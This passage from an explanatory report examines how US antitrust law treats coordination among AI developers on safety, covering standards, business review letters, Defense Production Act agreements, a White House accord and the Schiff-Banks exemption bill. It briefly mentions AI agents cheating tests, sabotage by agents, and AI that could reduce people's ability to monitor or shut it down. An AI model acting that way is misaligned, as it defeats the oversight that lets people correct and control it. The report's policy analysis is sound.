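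Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, made a similar criticism of Amodei's September essay. Mills reports that Gomez compared the calls for safety to a disguised anti-competitive scheme that would let "market-dominant" developers define the rules for everyone else. Gomez has a commercial interest too, since Cohere competes with those developers.

The economics of the industry partly support the critics. Vipra and Korinek found that the most capable models are expensive to train but very cheap to supply to each extra customer, which already favours a few large companies. They warned that concentration could lead to regulatory capture, where an industry shapes the rules meant to control it. They also thought open models made concentration less worrying, so a standard that excludes those models would remove one of the main checks on the largest companies. But they still recommended safety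 standards for the most capable models, partly because competition alone would not discipline such a concentrated market, and they acknowledged that criminals could misuse open models.

Miller's argument about testing costs is weaker for frontier models. If a developer spends $500 million to train a model, a $4 million audit adds 0.8% to that cost. Mills observes that the cost and scarcity of advanced chips keep out most startups before they have to comply with any rules. Miller gives no figures for the cost of testing, and he describes Amodei's proposal as being about frontier models, which a ten-person startup is unlikely to train.

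Thresholds can spare small firms in other cases. A rule might apply only to developers above a certain revenue, to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, or to models that show a dangerous capability in a screening test. A revenue threshold is easy to apply, but it would exempt a small company with a very dangerous model. A capability threshold fits the risk better, though the design of the screening test could be biased too.

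Thresholds do not resolve the complaint about open models, however. Meta can afford any audit, but it has published the weights of many of its models and cannot monitor people who run them on their own computers. The critics' case is strongest here, because a rule requiring such monitoring would cost Anthropic little and could end a rival's business model.

That still would not show that Anthropic's concern about safety is insincere. Allied admitted that it had conspired to keep plastic conduit out of the code and had a financial interest in doing so, yet the jury found that its fears about safety were partly genuine. A company's motives are hard to prove and do not determine whether its proposal is good. More useful questions are whether a less restrictive rule would give the same protection, and whether the company has supported that rule when someone proposed it.

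### Standards that are too low

Developers can also protect themselves with a standard that is too easy. Suppose five large developers have models that block between 91% and 95% of requests for help with cyberattacks, and they set the pass mark at 90%. A newcomer's model blocks 99.9%. All six developers get the same certificate, so a customer who sees only the certificate has no reason to prefer the newcomer. The five can also cite the standard when a regulator proposes a stricter one, or when a victim's lawyer asks why they did not do more.

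The standard is a minimum, so developers may exceed it, but it can still weaken the reward for doing so. European carmakers weakened a similar reward when they agreed not to advertise how recyclable their cars were. Publishing each model's score alongside the certificate would solve much of this problem.

An adequate standard can also become too low with age. Congress found in 2004 that standards bodies reaffirm or revise most of their standards every three to five years. That may be often enough for electrical conduit, but a test that was hard for AI agents to cheat in 2023 may be useless now. A standards body needs substantial agreement to change a test, so developers who find an old one convenient can keep it by refusing to agree to a new one.

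A balanced committee may not prevent this. Customers gain little from safeguards that protect strangers, so they and the developers might agree on a weak standard for pathogens. The committee would also need members who represent the public, such as health officials, and a rule that it cannot adopt a standard without their consent.

Private lawsuits are also much less likely to correct a standard that is too low than one that is too high. Indian Head could count the sales it lost when the code excluded its conduit, and a jury awarded it damages. Someone who falls ill because developers agreed on a weak test has lost no sales and may never have bought an AI model, so their antitrust suit would probably fail.

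## What government approval changes

Developers who worry that an agreement might be illegal can seek the government's support before acting on it. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests, because several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. The table ranks five kinds of official support from weakest to strongest.

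| Official support | How companies get it | Speed | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal encouragement | An official praises or requests the plan | Immediate | None |
| Voluntary accord | Companies and officials sign a public text | Days to weeks | None by itself |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department studies a written plan and replies | Weeks to months | The Department says it does not currently intend to sue |
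| Defense Production Act agreement | An agency sponsors it and the attorney general approves it | Months | A defence against federal and state antitrust suits |
| Binding legal duty | A legislature or regulator imposes it | Months to years | No liability for doing what a valid law requires |

### Officials who look the other way

The main case on informal encouragement is *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940). In the early 1930s, American refiners were making more petrol than they could sell, and small refiners that could not store their surplus sold it cheaply. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let industries write codes of competition and exempted conduct under an approved code from antitrust law. In 1934 Harold Ickes, the Interior Secretary, authorized a Socony-Vacuum vice president to set up committees to stabilize the petrol market. The large oil companies then chose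 small refiners as "dancing partners" and bought their surplus to keep it from lowering prices.

The companies argued that officials had known about the buying and encouraged it. The Supreme Court still upheld the criminal convictions of twelve companies and five individuals. It held that the buying was not immune just because officials knew of it and "winked at" it, since Congress had set out one way to get immunity and the companies had not used it. The buying also went on into 1936, after the Court had struck down the Recovery Act in May 1935 and ended any protection it gave.

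The companies had relied on Ickes, who served President Roosevelt, but Roosevelt's own Justice Department indicted them in 1936. An AI developer would be in much the same position if it joined its rivals in delaying a model because a White House adviser had suggested it.

### Business review letters

Companies can ask the Justice Department's Antitrust Division whether it intends to challenge a plan. They must describe the plan in writing and supply the relevant documents before they start, since the Division does not review conduct already under way. The Division can say that it does not currently intend to sue, say that it might, or decline to answer. It publishes the request and its reply, though companies can ask it to keep trade secrets confidential.

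Since the 1990s the Division has aimed to answer requests about joint ventures and information exchanges within 60 to 90 days of receiving all the documents. It can move faster in an emergency. In March 2020 it promised to answer requests about the pandemic within seven days of receiving the information it needed. On 4 April it cleared a plan by five medical suppliers, including McKesson and Cardinal Health, to help federal agencies get protective equipment to hospitals.

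A letter restrains only the Justice Department, whose Antitrust Division can change its mind later. It still greatly reduces the risk of criminal charges, and companies could cite the Division's reasoning if someone else sued them.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked unnamed antitrust experts whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection. Most opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help, and several suggested business review letters. One wanted the agencies to respond promptly, and another doubted that today's agencies would do the job well.

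The developers have a good precedent for sharing information about attacks. In 2014 the Division cleared a platform on which companies could anonymously share details of cyberattacks, partly because the companies would not exchange prices or similar commercial information. The Division would probably also clear the Frontier Model Forum's exchange of jailbreaks. It probably would not clear a coordinated pause, because it would have to announce that it was willing to let rivals delay their products together.

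### Agreements under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president powers over industry for the sake of national defence. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, notes that Title VII of the Act allows voluntary agreements that would normally break antitrust law. Section 708 sets out the procedure:

1. The president, or an agency acting for the president, finds conditions that may pose a direct threat to national defence or preparations for it.
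2. The agency consults the attorney general and the FTC, then develops the agreement with companies at meetings that a federal official chairs. The meetings are normally open to other interested people, and the agency keeps a full transcript.
3. The agency certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary.
4. The attorney general finds that the companies could not reasonably achieve its purpose with a less anticompetitive agreement, or with none, and publishes the finding.

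The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure for medical supplies in 2020. It held a public meeting in May, and the agreement took effect on 17 August.

Companies that follow the approved terms get a defence against civil and criminal cases under federal antitrust law and similar state laws, but not under Article 101. Unlike a business review letter, the defence works against private plaintiffs. The companies must prove that they qualify, and they lose the defence if they acted in order to break antitrust law. The agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it.

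The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so the three developers in the water-plant example might qualify. They could ask an agency to sponsor both their work on the fix and the 60-day wait. The attorney general would have to consider whether they could share the work and still choose their own release dates. A court would ask the same question later under the rule of reason, but this way the developers would know the answer before anyone delayed a model.

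A general slowdown would be much harder to approve. Its purpose is broad, so the attorney general could think of many less restrictive ways to pursue it, such as shared testing or outside evaluators.

The current administration also seems unlikely to sponsor one. By October 2026, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The headline suggests the administration suspected them of trying to keep competitors out.

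### Asking the government for a rule

Companies do not need government approval to lobby together. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had hired a publicity firm to turn the public and lawmakers against competing long-distance truckers. The firm placed material that appeared to come from independent groups, and the campaign helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not cover genuine attempts to influence legislation, even if the companies want to destroy their competitors. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) confirmed that this protection extends to lobbying executive branch officials. Lawyers call the protection the Noerr-Pennington doctrine.

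The protection does not cover a "sham", in which companies use the process itself to hurt a rival without caring about the result. An example is a series of baseless objections to a competitor's licence, filed only to waste its time and money.

Antitrust law's protection for joint lobbying does not cover a boycott meant to put pressure on the government. In 1983, about a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor people at public expense, stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal per se, although the lawyers were seeking a change in the law and the old fees were arguably too low. AI developers can therefore jointly ask Congress to require a six-month pause, but they cannot safely agree to withhold their models until it does.

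Lying to a regulator may also fall outside the doctrine. In 2003 the FTC accused the oil company Unocal of telling California officials that its research on cleaner petrol was free for others to use, while it was seeking patents on the results. California then wrote rules that overlapped with those patents. The FTC ruled that the doctrine did not automatically protect deliberate deception of this kind, and Unocal agreed in a 2005 settlement to stop enforcing the patents.

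A joint statement can be true and still mislead officials. Suppose a regulator asks five developers how soon they could monitor everything their agents do, and their honest answers would be 4, 6, 7, 9 and 12 months. If they instead send one joint letter saying the whole industry can be ready in 12 months, the letter is true, but the regulator doesn't learn that one developer needs only four.

The 1969 smog decree restricted such joint statements, but the carmakers had accepted it to settle a case. AI developers are under no similar decree, so their joint letter would probably count as protected lobbying.

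### The carmakers who sided with California

In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen announced a deal with California to cut the greenhouse gas emissions of their new cars nationwide by about 3.7% a year from the 2022 to the 2026 models. The deal was somewhat weaker than the rules adopted under President Obama, but much stricter than the Trump administration's plan to freeze the federal requirements at their 2020 level.

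The following month the Antitrust Division began investigating whether the four companies had illegally agreed with one another. Its head, Makan Delrahim, argued publicly that a good goal does not excuse collusion. He was right about the law, as the 1978 case against the engineers showed. If the companies had first agreed among themselves to sell only cars that met a certain standard, then taken their plan to California, the state's approval would not necessarily have protected them.

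The Department closed the inquiry in February 2020 without bringing a case or publishing its reasons. It probably lacked evidence of an agreement among the companies. Each could make its own deal with the state without promising its rivals anything, and the doctrine protected much of their lobbying. The terms also set only a minimum standard. Later in 2020, the companies and Volvo signed separate agreements with California.

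John Elias, a career official in the Division, told Congress in June 2020 that the Division's political leaders had ordered staff to open the inquiry the day after President Trump attacked the deal on Twitter. The Department denied acting for political reasons. The timing supports Elias's account but doesn't prove the leaders' motive.

An investigation like this can discourage cooperation even if it never reaches a court, because companies must pay lawyers, hand over documents and wonder whether a rival that stayed out of the deal made the safer choice. An administration that favours a group of AI developers might also overlook an agreement that shuts out their rivals. A developer that relies on an administration's goodwill therefore has little protection if the administration changes its mind or loses an election.

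### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, eleven days after the subscribers sued, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

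Each company promised four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

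The original text had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for their technical controls by 31 December 2026. They also promised to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a board committee meeting by then. Stan points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

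These terms carry little antitrust risk because a company can still hire an auditor early, hire three of them or publish all the auditors' findings. The shared deadlines set the latest date for each step, so unlike the installation dates alleged in the smog case, they don't keep a company from acting sooner.

#### An agreement with the government or among rivals?

The accord's four layers are promises that each company makes about its own models, which makes this part similar to the California deal. But the companies signed the same document, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). They also agreed to meet regularly to write new safety standards and best practices. Those standards will come from discussions among competitors, so this part is much closer to an agreement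 with one another.

Neither Mascellino nor webindia123 mentions any clause on competition law in the accord. Even a clause favorable to the companies would not have given them immunity, because a president cannot waive the Sherman Act by signing a letter. The government could have sponsored the companies' meetings under the Defense Production Act, but that would have required the attorney general's finding and the other steps in section 708. Under *Socony-Vacuum*, Trump's signature does not replace those steps.

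Andrew Ferguson is a vice chair of the task force and attended the December meeting. In September, as FTC chair, he had doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. His presence might make an FTC case over the accord less likely, but it would not stop a state or a subscriber from suing.

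Most of the danger comes from what the companies do at their regular meetings. If they agree that no one will release a model until an auditor has had it for 45 days, that is a joint delay, and the signed accord would help a plaintiff show how it came about. If they agree to keep all audit results secret, they are repeating the conduct in the recycling case. If they ask Nvidia to sell chips only to developers that follow their standards, they risk organizing a group boycott with the help of a supplier that almost every rival needs.

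The companies also have to describe the accord consistently. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, advises them to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. Amodei's phrase "voluntary and unilateral" fairly describes hiring an auditor, but it would be hard to defend if Anthropic adopted a release rule written at a meeting with its rivals.

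### Laws that require a pause or a safeguard

Legislation removes most of the antitrust problem because companies no longer need to agree with each other. If Congress required 30 days of outside testing before the release of any frontier model, every developer would have to wait, including those that would never have joined a voluntary agreement. Subscribers could not sue them under section 1 for obeying the law. One of the experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce preferred this approach, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentives to keep AI safe on their own.

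The protection covers only what the law requires. If the law requires developers to wait 30 days and they agree to wait 60, they have to defend the extra 30 days themselves. European companies likewise escape Article 101 only when the law leaves them no choice. A law that encouraged developers to agree on a safe pace would need a clear exemption to protect them.

An American state can protect private agreements from federal antitrust law, but it has to do more than permit them. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), California required wine dealers to follow prices that producers had chosen. The Supreme Court struck down the scheme because the state enforced the prices without reviewing whether they were reasonable. If a state let developers set their own release dates and enforced those dates without review, it would probably fail to protect the developers for the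 same reason.

Critics can reply that antitrust law will not stop developers from shaping the law together. The railroads in the *Noerr* case wanted to hurt the truckers and got the veto they sought. Six AI developers could ask Congress to require an audit that only large companies can afford, or to set a deadline that suits the slowest of them. If Congress agreed, the rule would bind everyone and be much harder to challenge than a private agreement.

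The accord gives this objection some force, because its signatories are already meeting to write standards and expect that governments may eventually turn its measures into law. Under *Allied Tube*, the plastic conduit case, those private meetings do not become protected lobbying just because a legislature may later copy the results, but the companies are free to ask Congress to do so.

A legislature still has advantages over a private committee. It can hear from startups, hospitals and people who never use AI, and voters can remove its members. It can also require each developer to report separately how soon it could meet a proposed standard, and penalize false answers. In the monitoring example, the legislature would learn that one company needs four months and could ask why the others need longer.

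## Proposed exemptions and guidance for AI safety

Congress could also make some safety agreements lawful without requiring anyone to join them. In July 2026 two senators and two members of the House introduced a bill that would let companies share information about certain AI dangers and, after notifying the Justice Department, agree to delay their models.

### The withdrawn guidelines

For 24 years, American companies could consult guidelines from the Justice Department and the FTC on how the agencies judged cooperation between competitors. The agencies withdrew these guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. The guidelines gave in-house lawyers something to cite, but the loss was probably modest for the largest AI developers. The guidelines did not mention AI, and their main safe harbour covered only companies that together held no more than 20% of a market.

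In February 2026 the agencies asked for public comments on a replacement. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and several other research groups urged them to cover AI security, according to Just Security. That summer, Just Security reported that no such guidance had appeared, and the agencies do not seem to have published any by early December.

Officials have sent mixed signals. In April, the administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. The same month, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Antitrust Division, said he wanted America to be an AI giant but did not want companies to break the law by sharing information and collaborating (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). A company lawyer could not safely approve a call to a rival based on either statement.

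### The cybersecurity precedent

The agencies faced a similar problem in 2014, when companies hesitated to warn each other about cyberattacks because their lawyers had told them that doing so might raise antitrust concerns. That April, the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint policy statement that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing".

The statement gave companies the views of two federal agencies, but states and private plaintiffs could still sue. Congress removed much of that risk 20 months later with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, under which sharing certain information about cyber threats, or helping another company deal with them, does not violate antitrust law. The Act mainly gave companies certainty and, as Just Security concedes, may not have changed much about what was legal.

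The Act is a good model for sharing information about AI dangers, but a poor one for coordinated pauses. Sharing details of a cyberattack was probably already lawful before 2015, whereas a court might hold a coordinated pause per se illegal. An exemption for pauses would therefore change the law much more than the Act did.

A statute can also lapse. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the 2015 Act expired in September 2025, and Congress has since revived it with short extensions, the latest through September 2026.

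### The Schiff-Banks bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced their bill on 23 July 2026 as S. 5105. Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced it in the House as H.R. 9914. The text, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, protects only work on six risks. These are that AI could:

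- be stolen, distilled, weaponized or developed by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by an organization they control, in a way that significantly threatens national security
- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
- disrupt critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health
- substantially reduce people's ability to monitor, control or shut down the AI
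- improve itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the dangers above
- be vulnerable to unauthorized access that creates a substantial risk of one of those dangers, or that benefits one of the four countries

The list includes the attack on water-treatment plants from the earlier example. It leaves out a chatbot's wrong answers, harm to teenage users and lost jobs. But developers could use the risk from self-improving AI to justify a very broad slowdown, because it was one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting one. They could argue that almost any large advance in a model's coding ability brings that risk closer.

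#### Sharing information

Companies could exchange information, software, data, staff or other assistance related to a covered risk, if they did so in good faith and exclusively for security. They would not need a contract or a notice. A researcher who found a serious weakness could call a rival company immediately. The joint research statute does not clearly protect such a call.

A company that received information would have to use it for security and have reasonable internal controls on other uses. If OpenAI told Google about a flaw in an unreleased model, for example, Google would need to keep its sales staff from exploiting the information.

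#### Delaying models

Companies could also agree to delay or limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI, if their only purpose was to reduce a covered risk. They would first have to send the head of the Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but could then begin the restriction without waiting for a reply.

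The bill sets no maximum length for a pause and does not require anyone to approve one. Under the Defense Production Act, by contrast, the attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose.

Just Security describes fairly modest uses. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model only to trusted partners, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.6. This can slow distillation, but if three developers have comparable models and one releases its model widely, Chinese developers can distil that one. The three might therefore agree to limit their early releases together. They might also agree to give the government more time for voluntary testing before release than the 30 days a recent executive order called for. The bill as worded would permit these agreements, but also much longer and broader ones.

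#### Proving the purpose

The exemption is an affirmative defence, so companies that rely on it in court must prove it is more likely than not that they acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of dealing with a covered risk. The purpose still counts as exclusive if no more than an insubstantial part of what they did served other purposes.

This test is demanding. In *Allied Tube*, the jury found that the steel company's fears about plastic conduit were partly genuine, but partly genuine fears would not pass this test.

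It could also penalize an honest pause. Suppose three developers wait 60 days to fix the weakness that threatens water plants, and a sales manager at one of them writes that the delay will help its weaker model catch up. A plaintiff would show the jury that email. If the jury decided catching up was a substantial part of the purpose, the company would lose its exemption and could face treble damages, because the bill has no limit on damages like the one in the joint research statute. Judges also seldom dismiss a case early when the defence depends on the defendant's motives, so a cautious lawyer might still advise against the pause.

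The test leaves out whether the delay was necessary. Developers with good motives could agree to pause for two years when a shared filter would have solved the problem in two months.

#### Notices and injunctions

The notices would be confidential. The public could not obtain them under freedom of information law, and the Antitrust Division could use them only in connection with the injunctions the bill allows.

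The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction against an agreement that violated antitrust law. The exemption would not block the injunction if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the attorney general showed that their actions were reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. A pause might increase those risks by stopping safety research that needs larger models, or by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

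This power is useful but covers only security. The attorney general could not use it to stop an honest pause on the grounds that it cost customers a great deal or bankrupted a small rival. If companies acting in good faith made the danger worse, they would have to stop but would owe nothing for the harm they had already done.

### Boycotts and divided markets

The bill's sponsors emphasize its limits. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page summary from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, lists price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolization as conduct that "stays illegal". *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), an announcement from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, claims that the bill "explicitly prohibits" these practices.

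Both descriptions are broader than the text. The exemption for sharing information and assistance has a clause that rules out price-fixing, market allocation, monopolization and boycotts, but the exemption for delays does not.

The omission probably matters little for price-fixing. If three developers agree to raise their monthly price from $20 to $25 during a pause, it would be hard to call the increase a limit on AI made exclusively for security.

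The exemption could cover some agreements to divide up customers. Suppose two developers agree that, until testing is finished, one will supply its new model only to hospitals and the other only to banks. This agreement allocates a market, but it also limits the deployment of AI, so the exemption covers it if the developers can prove their purpose.

Boycotts are the most serious case. The exemption is open to cloud companies and chipmakers as well as developers, and it does not specify whose AI they may limit. Three developers and two cloud companies could agree to refuse computing power to a fourth developer on the grounds that its next model was dangerous. If the fourth developer sued, the five companies would still have to prove their purpose, and a jury might well doubt that removing a competitor was only an insubstantial part of it. But a startup could run out of money before the case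 reached a jury.

The drafters may have had a good reason for the omission. Three developers that jointly cut off a customer for distilling their models are doing something that looks like a boycott, so a full ban on boycotts might prevent one of the responses to distillation that the sponsors want. That reason does not apply to boycotts of competitors that have not attacked anyone.

The 2015 Act had a stricter clause, which applied to everything the Act permitted. It also ruled out exchanging customer lists and information about future competitive plans, neither of which the Schiff-Banks bill mentions. Developers need some customer data to trace distillation, and they need to know each other's release dates to plan a joint delay. But release dates are also some of the most useful information a cartel of AI developers could exchange.

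### A smog-style agreement under the bill

In the earlier example, five developers agree to wait until at least 2028 to introduce a new tool for detecting sabotage by AI agents. Suppose the tool would use 5% of each company's computing power, and one company could have it running by March 2027. Like the American carmakers in the government's account, the developers are postponing a burdensome safeguard until a common date.

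The agreement could appear to fit the exemption for delays if the detection tool is an AI model, because the developers would be delaying the deployment of AI, and sabotage by agents falls under the risk of losing control. The exemption would not apply if the safeguard were a team of human reviewers.

The companies should fail the exclusive-purpose test, since waiting to save computing power is not an attempt to reduce a risk. But they would be unlikely to admit that reason in their notice. They might write that an early version would teach agents how to avoid detection, or that customers would put too much trust in a tool with gaps, and some of this might be true. The plaintiffs would look for internal documents about the cost, and for evidence that the company ready in March had found that its tool worked.

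The clause on price-fixing and boycotts would not help, even if it applied to delays, because it does not mention agreements to hold back a safeguard. The attorney general's power to stop agreements that increase overall risk fits this case better. The attorney general would need to show only that the delay was reasonably likely to leave people in more danger, not that there was bad faith.

If the developers sent no notice, they would have no exemption from ordinary antitrust law. A plaintiff would still have to prove that the agreement violated section 1. No court ever decided whether the carmakers' alleged delay violated it.

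| Who might object | Would they know of the agreement? | What they could seek |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Yes, if the developers sent a notice | An injunction, or criminal charges based on other evidence |
| FTC and the states | Only from a leak or their own investigation | An injunction, and in some cases damages |
| Subscribers | Only from a leak or news report | An injunction and treble damages, if they could show a loss |
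| A company that sells detection tools | It might notice that no developer will buy | An injunction and treble damages for lost sales |
| People harmed by sabotage | Only from a leak or news report | Probably nothing under antitrust law |

The Justice Department might be the only outsider that knew, and the bill would not require it to investigate or tell anyone what it decided. An administration friendly to the five companies could ignore the notice, and voters would have no way to find out.

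The notice could even help the developers. Today, they could not defend the delay on safety grounds because of the 1978 engineers' case. Under the bill, they could send a confidential notice with a respectable explanation and have a defence ready if anyone sued. The company that sells detection tools would be best placed to expose them, much as independent manufacturers showed California that exhaust devices were possible.

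### How the text changed

Latta had proposed an earlier version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), dated 18 June. It covered the same six risks in slightly different words and put the same burden of proof on companies, but differed on delays and on what officials could do about them.

| | June amendment | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| What companies could do to arrange a delay | Exchange information and assistance to coordinate their strategies | Coordinate or enter into agreements |
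| Who would receive the notice | The attorney general and the FTC | The head of the Antitrust Division |
| Who could seek an injunction under the text | The attorney general or the FTC | The attorney general |
| What officials could object to | Bad faith, or unreasonable anticompetitive acts | Failure to prove the purpose, or an increase in overall risk |

The June text let companies discuss a delay without clearly letting them agree to one, so the July wording is more useful to them. But the sponsors also removed a provision that let either agency end the companies' protection by deciding that they had behaved in an unreasonably anticompetitive way. That power would have made the exemption less reliable, since an official could have used it for political reasons. It would also have let the government act against a pause that was sincere but far too long.

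Before introducing their own bill, Schiff and Banks tried to attach the exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. They filed an amendment on 13 July so that the Senate could take it up later (Congressional Record, 2026). The amendment kept the June wording on delays but dropped the notice to the FTC. In September, Gold (2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year, but the article's title, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, suggests that the exemption did not stay in the bill.

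The U.S. House sent the separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, according to the House's official record. Neither chamber appears to have voted on it. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Supporters and critics

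The bill has an unusually broad group of supporters. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) lists supporters including Google, the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the conservative America First Policy Institute. Google is the only frontier developer on the list.

Most supporters argue that rivals need to share what they know about foreign attacks. According to Schiff's summary, Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges from Anthropic's models. In a statement published by Senator Jim Banks's office, Gail Slater, who led the Antitrust Division in 2025, called the exemption well designed to limit the competition risks of sharing information.

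No supporter quoted in the two senators' announcements mentions delaying a model. The case for delays comes mainly from Just Security, which argues that the burden of proof, the notice and the injunctions make abuse "highly unlikely". That is probably right for information sharing, but for delays it depends heavily on the attorney general reading the notices and being willing to act.

The best-known critics spoke in September, after Amodei had asked for a waiver to let developers discuss a slowdown. They mostly attacked that idea rather than the details of the July bill.

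Ferguson, then the FTC chair, explained at Georgetown University why he doubted the companies' sincerity, as Godoy reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026). He said that companies asking for regulation wanted barriers to entry to protect them from challengers, and that an antitrust exemption would make this worse. He said he was giving his personal opinion, and he did not name Anthropic.

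His argument makes economic sense. If four companies agree to slow down, a fifth can take their customers unless regulation keeps it out, so a cartel would want both the agreement and the regulation. The Schiff-Banks bill imposes no regulation, but companies could achieve something similar by cutting off a rival's computing power under the exemption for delays.

Senator Josh Hawley objected the same day at a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing. He said "Absolutely not," and that he would not let three or four of the most powerful companies in history collude. Senator Ted Cruz accused AI executives of using warnings of disaster to lock in a monopoly, and suggested that companies about to destroy the world should stop. *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026) reposts the remarks from Politico. Hawley and Cruz are Republicans, as are Banks and Latta, so the dispute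 does not follow party lines.

Cruz has a point about extreme danger, since a company that expected a disaster would have its own reasons to stop. But each company might believe that its rivals would build the same thing anyway. Hawley's objection is harder to answer, because the bill would let the three largest developers make an agreement that no outsider except the Justice Department knew about.

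The Trump administration's complaint about "moat-digging", which Law360 quoted in a headline, closely resembles Ferguson's. It is consistent with the administration's April promise on distillation, because an official can want companies to share warnings about Chinese accounts without wanting them to slow AI development together. A bill that covered only information sharing might therefore face less opposition.

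Most of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November preferred guidance to an exemption. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not say how many experts it consulted, so their responses are more useful as arguments than as a poll. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Others feared that Congress would write an incoherent law, or one that new technology would soon make obsolete. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination, to avoid a gradual erosion of the rules.

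The agencies could issue guidance without waiting for Congress, and it could do much of what the bill would do for information sharing. It would do far less for a coordinated pause. One expert doubted that agencies are allowed to weigh safety against competition at all after the engineers' case, and guidance cannot overrule the Supreme Court or stop subscribers from suing.

The same expert preferred guidance partly because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can change a statute. Developers may see that as a drawback, since they would be relying on the agencies that withdrew the 2000 guidelines without replacing them.

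## Conditions for allowing safety agreements

The Schiff-Banks bill depends heavily on why companies act. Another approach is to limit what they may agree to do, which is easier to check. A judge can more easily tell whether a contract has an end date than why an executive signed it.

### Going further and publishing

The European Commission's safe harbour lets companies agree on a minimum standard but not a maximum one. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority took a similar position on environmental agreements in October 2023. Its *Green agreements guidance* lists limits on quality or innovation among the terms "very likely to be unlawful", along with restrictions on developing greener products.

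A ban on caps mainly stops developers from jointly slowing safety work, with almost no loss of speed or secrecy. A determined group could evade the ban by writing a minimum into their agreement and privately promising not to exceed it. The only sign visible to outsiders might be that five very different companies all monitored exactly 2% of their agents' actions, year after year.

A safety agreement should leave each member free to adopt a safeguard early and to publish its findings. This condition comes from the 1969 smog decree, which barred the carmakers from restricting each other's installation dates or publicity. It also protects safety work, but a developer that explains how it stopped an attack may also reveal how the attack works. Companies could evade the condition by never finishing their pre-publication review of a finding. One remedy would be to let any member publish after 90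 days unless an official outside the industry objected.

### Starting and ending a delay

Felstead would let developers agree to pause if they used a "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable process" and could show that the pause reduced a risk. He would allow such pauses only in response to narrow triggers, such as a newly discovered weakness or a dangerous ability that a model unexpectedly develops.

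Requiring an agreement to name the risk and set an end date keeps developers from delaying products for longer than the danger requires. However, naming the risk may alert attackers, and the agreement may end before the risk is fixed. Developers could also evade the time limit by renewing the agreement. Six consecutive 60-day delays last almost a year, so each renewal should require new evidence. A risk defined as broadly as "AI that improves itself" would justify renewing the agreement indefinitely.

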